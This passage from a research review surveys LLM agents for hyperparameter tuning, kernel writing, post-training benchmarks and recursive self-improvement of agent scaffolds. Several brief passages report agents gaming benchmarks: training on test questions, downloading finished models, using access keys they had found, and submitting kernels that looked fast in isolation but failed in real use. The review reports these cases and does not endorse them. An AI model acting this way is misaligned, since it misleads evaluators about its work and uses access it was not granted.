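Suppose 40% of the good trials used a learning rate near 0.05, compared with 10% of the rest. The ratio is 4, so TPE will probably try similar rates again. If a rate near 0.15 appears in 10% of the good trials and 30% of the rest, its ratio is a third. Trials that crash are grouped with the rest, which steers TPE away from settings that need too much memory.

CMA-ES instead draws proposals from a single bell-shaped distribution,

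$$x \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C),$$

where $m$ is the centre, $\sigma$ the overall step size and $C$ a matrix that records which settings to change together. After a batch of trials, it moves $m$ towards the best ones, adjusts $\sigma$, and stretches $C$ in the directions that led to better scores. A deeper network needs more memory, for example, so it may run only with a smaller batch of text. If the successful trials combine the two, later proposals will tend to combine them as well. CMA-ES can learn this without any information about what a layer or a batch is.

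### The original results

The table gives the average of the best scores from the three runs, in bits per byte, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting configuration scored about 0.991.

| Method | Average best score | Standard deviation between runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
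| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design, Qwen | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version, Qwen | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

The language models restricted to the fixed list failed in opposite ways. The agent limited to 14 settings rarely crashed, but it changed them very little between trials. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between consecutive trials was 0.057, compared with 0.413 for TPE. LLAMBO made much larger changes. In its original design, almost half of the language model's proposals ran out of memory, even though the model had a record of every failed trial.

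Code editing improved Qwen's score from 0.9904 to 0.9814 (lower is better). The agent could change more than the 14 settings, and it could read the script to work out what each setting did. Code editing helped only if the model could write working code. A version of Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters made no progress, and 87–94% of the scripts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, failed.

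### What the language model added to Centaur

Qwen replaced every CMA-ES proposal that Centaur passed to it. In one trial, CMA-ES suggested a batch of 133,143 text fragments and long-range attention in every layer. Qwen changed the batch to 131,072, a power of two that suits the chip, and chose short-range attention, which saves memory. It also raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The trial set a new best score for that run.

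In the same run, the language model made 88 of the 275 proposals (32%) but only 6 of the 24 improvements (25%), so its proposals were slightly less likely than the optimiser's to set a new best. Centaur still beat CMA-ES alone on average, and its results varied much less between runs. Some of the benefit probably came indirectly, because CMA-ES also learned from the trials that the language model chose.

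The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen did about as well in Centaur as the larger one, averaging 0.9766. When the larger model chose 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, well behind CMA-ES alone. Occasional suggestions from even a weak model seem to be enough for most of the gain. A few fixed rules, such as rounding batch sizes to powers of two, might also provide some of it. Adding those rules to CMA-ES would be an easy way to test how much the hybrid depends on a language model.

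### More runs and other models

The original difference between TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 was 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs of either method. That is too small to rank the methods from three runs. Ferreira and colleagues have since added runs and models, and by May 2026 the order had reversed, with the agent averaging 0.9753 over five runs and TPE 0.9755 over eight. This difference is no more meaningful, so the result is best treated as a tie.

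The added runs also change the explanation for the poor results on the fixed list of 14 settings. Limited to those settings, the agent averaged 0.9757 with Opus 4.6 and 0.9752 with Opus 4.7, both level with TPE. The restriction evidently didn't hinder a strong model much, and much of Qwen's bad result came from its weakness as an optimiser. However, a newer model didn't always help. Opus 4.7 did poorly when it edited the code, averaging 0.9790.

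Centaur with Opus 4.6 stayed ahead, at 0.9738 over eight runs. If it were no better than TPE, a lead this consistent would turn up by chance about 5.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but the researchers compared nine combinations of method and Claude model with TPE. If none of the nine were better, at least one would look this good roughly 40% of the time, assuming independent tests (these were not quite independent). Centaur did not beat TPE with Opus 4.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody has explained why Opus 4.6 would be different.

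Human choices in the setup helped the classical methods. People set the ranges, and the list of 14 settings reflected Karpathy's judgment about what was worth changing, because the extraction program collected the values he had given capitalised names. Leaving out the cost of running the language model, however, helped the agents, especially the code-editing agent, which writes a whole script for every trial.

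Later work on *autoresearch* suggests that the 14 settings were a small part of what could be improved. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's automated research system lowered the best known score from 0.9372 to 0.9109, a compute multiplier of about 1.3. These scores may be hard to compare with those of Ferreira and colleagues because the setups differ, but Recursive's improvement of 0.0263 is larger than TPE's entire gain of about 0.016 over Karpathy's starting configuration. A complete system set the record, so the result doesn't show how much the model contributed and how much the search around it did.

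### When prior knowledge helps

TPE has to learn about a problem from its trials, whereas a language model was trained on text about similar ones. The model should therefore have its biggest advantage when there are few trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 machine learning projects from public repositories. After a baseline run, each method had five attempts to choose better settings. A score of 0 meant the final result matched the baseline, and 1 meant it reached the performance reported for the project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305, compared with −0.034 for random search and −0.113 for TPE.

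The test probably exaggerates the gap. TPE normally starts with random trials (ten by default in Optuna, a popular implementation), so five attempts may end before it has built a useful model. Huai and colleagues also scored the last attempt rather than the best, which penalises a method that finishes with an exploratory trial, although users would in practice keep the best configuration. The agents' advantage also varied by field. Sonnet scored 0.877 on the two tasks involving graphs but −0.025 on the three in natural language processing, where random search scored 0.034.

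*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared a language model with classical search for tuning models of tabular data, such as spreadsheets. The language model had an early lead, but only because it started from a sensible default configuration. When classical search started from the same default, it caught up within a few trials and then overtook the language model. The language model's own proposals made no measurable difference on new data.

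*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) separated knowledge from search more cleanly. The paper introduced Sara, an agent that controls a Bayesian optimiser. The optimiser fits a smooth surface to the results so far, estimates the uncertainty at each point, and suggests which point to try next. Sara can accept the suggestion, request another within a narrower range, or choose a different point. The researchers compared Sara with Ax, a classical optimiser, and with LLAMBO and Centaur, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model throughout. The table shows how far the typical run ended from the best possible result.

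| Task | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function with 10 unnamed settings | 4.33 | 17.37 | 11.72 | 4.00 |
| Simulated Suzuki reaction, with a description | 1.31 | 38.61 | 20.47 | 0.46 |
| Simulated Buchwald reaction, with a description | 7.43 | 38.78 | 66.87 | 0.34 |
| Tuning a neural network (Covertype data), with a description | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 |

On the artificial function, the language model had no prior knowledge to use, so nearly all of Sara's performance came from the optimiser, and it did about as well as Ax. In the chemistry simulations, the description let the language models start with sensible temperatures and amounts of catalyst. LLAMBO then stalled, while Sara used the optimiser to refine its early guesses. Centaur's poor results are another reason to doubt that its lead on Karpathy's script would carry over to other tasks, although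 it uses CMA-ES, which often needs more trials than Bayesian optimisation.

When the researchers hid the optimiser's predictions and suggestions from the agent, it did worse on random functions with 12 or 16 settings. But it improvised, and in some runs it wrote its own Bayesian optimiser in Python. It sometimes recognised well-known test functions despite their disguised names and used what it remembered about them. With the optimiser available, the agent could start accepting every suggestion until the researchers instructed it to make its own decisions. Sara is close to what Gwern predicted, a general agent that uses a specialised tool, but its advantage depended on having relevant knowledge and using it.

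### A model trained to write kernels

A company can also specialise a language model by training it for one job. Du, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Smith*, trained a model with 235 billion parameters to improve kernels inside an evolutionary search much like AlphaEvolve's. Their method relied on general models as teachers:

1. The researchers collected 59,000 pieces of neural network code from public repositories.
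2. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a general model, rewrote them as kernels and tried to speed them up. The researchers kept correct translations and successful speedups, which gave them more than 200,000 examples for their own model to imitate.
3. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro then spent 40 rounds improving each of a smaller set of problems that experts had checked. The researchers kept only the most productive steps.
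4. For each of these steps, their model wrote eight revisions of the same kernel. Reinforcement learning with GRPO favoured the revisions with the largest speedups.

The results depended on which steps the model was trained on. When Du's team used every step, later examples contained excellent kernels from earlier in the search, and the model learned to copy them. Training only on first steps also worked badly, because these were mostly translation and taught the model little about making a kernel faster.

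The team tested the result on KernelBench, a set of 100 easy, 100 medium and 50 hard problems. Each problem includes ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the task is to write a kernel that gives the same output in less time. In the table, a speedup of 2 means the kernel took half as long as the original code, and slower kernels count as 0.

| KernelBench result | Kernel-Smith | Claude Opus 4.6 |
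|---|---|---|
| Average speedup, easy | 2.30 | 2.14 |
| Average speedup, medium | 7.77 | 5.83 |
| Average speedup, hard | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| Average of the three levels | 3.70 | 3.33 |
| Correct kernels | 96.3% | 99.3% |

Kernel-Smith's overall lead comes almost entirely from the medium problems. Claude was about twice as good on the hard ones and more often correct. An average speedup also gives a lot of weight to a few very large gains, and DeepSeek's teacher model also beat Claude on that measure, with a score of 3.44. The data should be treated with caution because the published results for two other models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

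Du and colleagues put every model through the same 40-round search, and a general Qwen model with as many parameters as Kernel-Smith averaged only 2.20. This is good evidence that specialised training helps. But the comparison doesn't test a general agent against a specialised tool, because Claude used a purpose-built search and Kernel-Smith learned from two general models.

Developers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two widely used programs for running language models, accepted kernels from the system. One kernel was 4.78 times as fast as the code it replaced in SGLang, but SGLang as a whole usually responded less than 1% faster, and it was slower in one of 24 tests. In LMDeploy, a kernel that ran 1.36 times as fast raised total output by about 2–3%. The overall gains were small because each kernel did only a small part of the work, as with AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time.

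### Kernels in working software

Newer results are mixed. *KernelZero* (2026) reports that a compact model trained to write kernels was competitive with much larger general models on KernelBench. The benefit of specialised training can be especially large on less common hardware. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. It produced correct kernels for 73 of the 100 easy problems and 35 of the 100 medium ones, compared with 20 and 1 for Qwen3.6-35B, a general open model.

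General agents did far better in *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test based on real AI models. The new kernels had to beat code that experts had already optimised, which is much harder than beating ordinary PyTorch. Dr. Kernel, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, wrote correct code for 53 of 132 tasks, while Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, did so for 131. On complete blocks of a network, Claude Code's correct kernels were on average 4.74 times as fast as the experts' versions, while Dr. Kernel's were slightly slower than the experts'. The comparison was uneven, however, because Claude Code typically spent hours on each task and Dr. Kernel is a much smaller model.

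The ranking changed when the researchers put the kernels into complete AI models. They gave each agent a score that combined speed, correctness and the share of models that still worked. After they removed the kernels that caused obvious failures, Dr. Kernel scored 0.63 and Claude Code 0.35. The models ran about 2% slower with Dr. Kernel's kernels than before, so its lead came mainly from breaking fewer of them. The best system, KDA, scored 1.11. It uses the same Claude model as Claude Code, within a scaffold that plans and reviews its work. All 11 of its test models worked, compared with 6 for Claude Code, though its kernels improved overall performance by only about 13%. On this task, a more careful process around a general model helped more than specialised training or kernels that were faster in isolation.

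### Which tasks suit which system

A classical optimiser is hard to beat when someone has reduced the problem to a list of numerical settings and there is time for hundreds of trials, especially if each trial is short. General agents have the advantage when there are only a few trials and they understand what the settings do, or when the best improvement isn't on the list. Improvements outside the list matter more for AI research. For example, tuning an LSTM's settings could not have produced the Transformer.

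Training a specialised model is worthwhile when an organisation has many similar tasks that a program can score, because the training cost is then spread over thousands of kernels. Specialised training probably helps most where general models have seen few examples, as may be the case for Ascend chips. But developers have to repeat the training to keep up with general models, and Kernel-Smith was already only slightly better than its own teacher model.

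None of these experiments tested whether a discovery would still work at frontier scale. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a much larger test using a related contest, in which the goal is to train a small language model quickly. It made 153 runs with 18 general models, and some runs lasted eight days on eight chips. Its researchers still lacked "strong conviction" that methods from such contests would scale. Even so, the agents' tie with TPE is a better result for general systems than it first appears, because the task suited TPE and used only a small part of what an agent can do.

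## Benchmarks of whether general agents can do AI research

An agent can improve an AI system in three ways. It can change how a training run goes, for example by training for longer or choosing a better learning rate. It can change how the model learns by rewriting the loss, the update rule or the source of the correct answers. It can also change its own scaffold, such as the rules it follows for remembering failed experiments. TPE can make only some changes of the first kind, while people invented Muon and GRPO by making changes of the second kind. A better scaffold helps the agent on its next task, whereas a better learning algorithm helps only after someone has used it to train the agent's successor.

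### Rewriting a training algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the first two kinds of change. It used ten research repositories, each with code for a different method of producing or altering a model. One teaches a language model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and another trains an image generator to make more attractive pictures. Two do no training as they stand. One of these averages 72 versions of an image classifier, and the other prunes a language model by removing many of its parameters.

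The agent has four hours on one chip to read the code, edit it and test ideas against a quick stand-in for the real score. It then submits only its code. The researchers run that code from the beginning for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use. In one task, the agent can test its model on a standard set of mathematics problems, but the final score comes from harder competition problems. The researchers also run the original code under the same conditions, so a submission can't win merely by getting more compute.

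To combine ten different metrics, Chi and colleagues converted them to one scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the metric allows scores 1. If the original algorithm's result is $x_b$ and the best possible value is $x^*$, a submission that improves the result to $x$ scores

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{x - x_b}{x^* - x_b}.$$

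The study tested six models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. This gave 29 configurations, and each attempted every task once. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, at 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.191 and Kimi K3 at 0.174. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, and 19 of those produced no usable model.

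The scale makes the agents look weaker than they were, because a score of 1 was impossible on most of the tasks. The pruning task measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. The original algorithm left a perplexity of 53.4, and the best submission reduced it to 13.0. That submission earned only 0.42, because Chi and colleagues apply the formula to the logarithm of perplexity and count a perplexity of 1 (predicting every word with certainty) as the optimum. Even the unpruned model, with a perplexity of about 11, would score about 0.46. Many of the failures were also narrow. Roughly half of the 124 low scores lie between 0.095 and 0.1, a difference that could easily come from chance when each configuration has only one attempt.

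However, much of the success came from two tasks, Sokoban and pruning, where the average was about 0.34 and 0.33. The average on the other eight was only about 0.12. In the task of fine-tuning a coding model, no configuration improved much on the original algorithm, which solved 12.7% of problems, compared with 13.8% for the best submission.

### What the agents changed

Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the changes in 280 submissions, leaving out Kimi K3's. It found nothing to classify in 17 of them. Another 141 changed only how training was run, usually its length and how often the model was saved. The remaining 122 changed how the model learned. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Without the Sokoban task, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128.

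The share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% at the lowest effort level to 64% at the highest, while the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Among the OpenAI models, the number of evaluations a typical agent ran in its four hours also rose with more effort, from 4 to 16. More effort didn't help every model, though, as Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.288 at medium effort and 0.225 at the maximum.

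Stronger models attempted changes such as rewriting the loss more often, and they might have scored better whatever they changed, so the result does not show that any agent could gain 0.1 this way. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not randomised. Their category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes changes to the training data, which they elsewhere treat as separate from algorithm design.

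The best submissions mostly applied methods that people had already invented. In the Sokoban task, the original code used reinforcement learning, so the model learned good moves by trial and error. Several agents instead generated many puzzles, used a specialised puzzle solver to label each position with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. Some of the resulting models solved every test puzzle. The agents' contribution was the idea of using the solver to produce training data. This is a good use of a specialised tool, but it works only for problems that the solver can already solve.

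On the averaging task, one agent first rebuilt the testing procedure so that each trial took 0.38 seconds instead of about 190. It then compared five ways to combine the 72 classifiers. The best was a "greedy soup", which adds a classifier to the average only if the result improves. Learning the weights with the optimiser Adam did almost as well. Greedy soup came from the same human researchers as the simple average in the original code. A general agent had again set up a search and left much of the work to a narrow method.

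Chi and colleagues argue that algorithm design matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a better algorithm benefits every later training run, while hardware limits how fast a kernel can run and the supply of human text is finite. That seems to undervalue data. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer training text gave a much larger compute multiplier than newer model designs. Later training runs can also reuse a better method of filtering text.

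AI4AI-Bench also doesn't show whether general or specialised systems are better, because it compares submissions only with each repository's original code. The benchmark didn't include a four-hour run of TPE to tune each repository's settings, which would have been a natural comparison for the 141 submissions that didn't change the learning algorithm. Human researchers didn't attempt the tasks either, so a score of 0.250 could be far below what an expert would achieve in four hours, or above it.

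### Comparisons with people

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a kernel and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. METR collected 71 attempts of up to eight hours from 61 experts, and tested agents based on the leading models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

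In 2024, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on AI research engineering tasks when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents worked quickly but gained much less from extra time than the experts did. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried that task.

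Newer models have made such comparisons difficult. METR now often reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. When METR introduced this measure in 2025, its test suite included the RE-Bench tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. This estimate counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider these estimates reliable. The eight-hour tasks on which people outperformed agents in 2024 are now too short to tell the best agents apart, and longer tasks with human results are expensive to create.

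### Training a model for a particular test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a larger part of the research process. Post-training turns a model that only continues a text into one that follows instructions and answers questions. In each run, an agent receives a small model that has not been post-trained, one of seven tests to prepare the model for, a chip for ten hours, and internet access. With four models and seven tests, a full evaluation has 28 runs. The agent gets no starter code or training data, and it may not train on the test questions or substitute another model.

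In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 prepared a Google model for a programming test. It collected 203,178 examples, filtered out some that resembled the test questions, and started training. When training timed out after almost six hours, 38% complete, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. It then fixed an error caused by a missing file and used the remaining time for a second round of training. The Google model's score rose from zero to 37.3%, for $4.62 in language model fees. Most of the agent's work was competent engineering under a deadline rather than invention.

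Scores have risen quickly. The next table combines results from Rank and colleagues with newer ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The benchmark's creators tightened its protections against cheating in July, but the scores of models tested both before and after changed by only about a point, so the results are roughly comparable.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained starting models | 7.5 |
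| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1 |
| Starting models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 |

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly higher official score for Opus 4.8, 33.84. The table does not include the newest models. For instance, Gao and colleagues examined official runs by the later Claude Fable 5 but did not report its score.

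Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raises the starting models' score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training, so part of the agents' gain comes from teaching a model to answer in the right format. The developers' score of 51.1 isn't a fair human baseline either. Their teams used thousands of chip-hours, but they were building assistants for general use, while each agent prepares a model for one test. Because of this narrower goal, GPT-5.1 Codex Max could train Google's Gemma model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

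Some agents also tried to cheat by training on test questions, downloading a finished model, or using access keys they had found. Others used a larger model to generate training data, which the rules allow if the larger model runs locally. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 of its 28 runs and scored 36.36 in Gao and colleagues' own evaluation. Training on a larger model's output is an effective way to produce a small model, but it can't by itself produce a model better than the best existing one.

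### Better scaffolds and specialised training

GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, scored 7.3 points higher running in TrainExplorer than in the general-purpose Claude Code. In TrainExplorer, it also beat GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex. TrainExplorer is a hybrid that runs several copies of a general model within a research procedure that people designed. A planning agent first chooses possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. Other agents then propose an experiment, write the code and analyse the result. Each experiment changes only one component, so the agents can tell what caused any improvement.

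Both parts of the procedure seem to help. In a test on one of the four starting models, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning stage and 34.2 without the rule about changing one thing at a time. The planning stage also made the agents search more widely. TrainExplorer switched to a different training strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. A hand-built procedure can therefore partly correct agents' tendency to keep refining their first idea.

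Gao and colleagues specialised the model instead. They turned published research into 281 training tasks, had frontier models attempt them, and kept only sessions that followed good practice and produced a measurable gain. They then trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to imitate the 324 remaining sessions. Its score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, compared with 27.8 for the much larger GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. The Qwen model completed at least one successful training run in only 15 of the 28 settings before this training, and in all 28 afterwards.

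As with Kernel-Smith, the specialised model depended on general models as teachers. Its training tasks also closely resembled the benchmark, and most of its early gains came from fixing output formats and getting it to stop writing at the right point. Gao and colleagues have not used it to train its own successor. The result is good evidence that specialised training can make a small model reliable at one kind of research engineering, but weaker evidence that such training would help with an unfamiliar research problem.

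### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

People wrote TrainExplorer's procedure, but Jenny Zhang and colleagues had already explored whether an agent could write its own in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Useful proofs like this are almost impossible to find, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on tests instead.

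The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, and the parent edits its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. Because the archive keeps many agents, including mediocre ones, a change that doesn't help at first can still lead to a better agent later. These edits added better tools for viewing and editing files, and the ability to generate several solutions and choose between them.

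Over 80 rounds, the DGM's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improved scaffolds also helped when used with other language models. Keeping the editing agent fixed or removing the archive worsened results, so both self-modification and the hand-designed search contributed.

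The underlying language model and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive never changed. The DGM also assumes that an agent that is better at ordinary programming will be better at editing itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants instead of by its own score alone. This measure is closer to Yudkowsky's $k$ because it reflects whether an improvement leads to others.

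### AIDE² and the test of recursion

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, tests agents on research tasks rather than ordinary programming. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two nested loops:

1. An outer agent reads the code and scores of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works on machine learning problems, difficult scheduling and planning problems, and improvements to other agents' scaffolds. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task, so it can't do better just by spending more.
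3. While it works, the agent sees one score. The software then grades its final solutions on data it has never seen.
4. If the average hidden grade beats the previous best, the rewritten agent becomes the one that the outer agent edits next.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the software accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two other full runs, the software accepted two and four rewrites. The hidden grades mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received one had beaten the current best on the visible score.

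Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Higher is better throughout.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
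| WeatherBench 2 (improving a weather model) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains carried over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. But the starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older one, so the human-designed agent is a more demanding comparison. The final agent was clearly better than the human-designed agent in programming contests and weather forecasting. On the two machine learning benchmarks, which are closest to AI research, the differences were about the size of the measurement error.

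The final agent also cheated less on a separate kernel-writing test. Srikanth's team measured how often a kernel that was fast by itself crashed or lost most of its speed advantage in a real training run. The failure rate was 55% for the starting agent's kernels, 32% for the final agent's and 39% for the human-designed agent's. The final agent's rate is still high, but selecting for higher scores evidently did not make the problem worse.

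Much of the improvement came from two changes. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, whereas the final one divided its effort among five broad strategies, using a classical rule called UCB1 to balance promising strategies against neglected ones. The final agent also replaced the full history of the search with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. This left more of the budget for experiments and prevented crashes when the history became too long for the model to read. The agent had also added a rule to avoid picking a solution that had scored well by luck, but this had no effect because the formula could never alter the ranking.

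The new scaffold helped other language models too. On ALE-Bench, the fairly cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the new scaffold, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the original one. But on MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance. Good scaffolding can evidently make up for a weaker model on some tasks, and it may matter less as models improve.

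Although Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, the main run did not meet the stricter definition, under which the improved system must carry out the next round of improvement. Weco's human-designed agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites of the agents being improved. People also chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a change, and nobody retrained the language models.

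The researchers ran a separate experiment, the "ignition test", to see whether an improved agent was better at making improvements. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-designed agent in charge of three others. All six runs began by editing the same agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 in the runs led by the improved agent and 0.782 in those led by the human-designed one. The runs led by the improved agent reached their final level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to establish a difference. The changes to the agent's code had therefore made it better at research tasks but not measurably better at improving agents, which is the ability Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

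### The cost of checking each change

Srikanth and colleagues could not settle the ignition test because each run required a full evaluation of the resulting agent, which made more runs too expensive. Evaluating a rewritten agent cost far more than proposing it, so they used a strong model for the outer loop and a cheap one for the agents under test.

Other systems have the same problem to different degrees. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a run in which language models used about 15,000 tokens (fragments of text) to devise an improvement, or about 0.03% of the total, while the tests used about 45 million. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the DGM in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, 100 rounds of self-modification used about 33 million tokens and the evaluations about 50.6 million. The ratio depends on how many tests each system runs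 and how much an agent has to write to make a change.

Small gains are especially expensive to confirm. Suppose an agent succeeds at half its tasks, and a change might raise that to 51%. If the old and new versions each make $n$ attempts, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

A gain of one percentage point is twice that size only if $n$ is at least 20,000, while a gain of five points needs only 800 attempts. In the AIDE² runs, several rejected rewrites were within 0.007 of the best grade, well within the noise, so the loop may have discarded some real improvements. It may also have accepted a change that scored well by chance, and every later rewrite would then have built on it.

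*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any reliable method of confirming an improvement needs a number of test runs that grows at least in proportion to $1/u$, where $u$ is the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score. Reducing the gap from 10% to 1% therefore requires at least ten times as many runs. Developers can avoid this by moving to harder tasks, where the gap is large again, but harder research tasks usually take longer to run.

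Testing a change to how a model learns also takes a lot of compute, because it means training a model. In AI4AI-Bench, the agents' language model fees came to $5,334, while retraining could take up to about 2,800 chip-hours, even though the models being trained were tiny by frontier standards. Planning and failed attempts also use up the budget, so there may not be enough left to complete and verify even a promising change, as *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) points out.

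One response is to test less. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent revises itself using records of its earlier revisions, without scoring each version on the tasks it will later face. This saves money but removes the safeguard that rejected 92 of the 99 rewrites in AIDE². Reusing the same tests isn't enough either. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, explains that an agent eventually learns everything those tests can measure and then stops improving. Researchers at Cambridge, Nvidia and Flower Labs have proposed a method to get past this limit, and they expect it to need less compute too.

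## What is observed inside AI companies

Benchmarks use small models and short deadlines, so they can't show how much agents contribute to frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how their researchers use AI, and METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how AI use affected Anthropic's pace of progress. The two companies control most of what outsiders can see, and both sell the systems they describe. But these figures cover general agents in everyday use, whereas Google's AlphaEvolve results came from a hybrid system working on selected problems.

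### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

The fullest company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. By May 2026, the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the shared code the company runs. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

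Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Another reason for caution is that if output rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who had handed most of their coding to Claude were probably not typing more than before, so the likely explanation is that Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's code and that the other 20% includes files generated by other programs. Claude's true share may therefore be well above 80%, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

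Some of the extra code also does work that people would have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic benefited from the fixes but didn't save four years of an engineer's time, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

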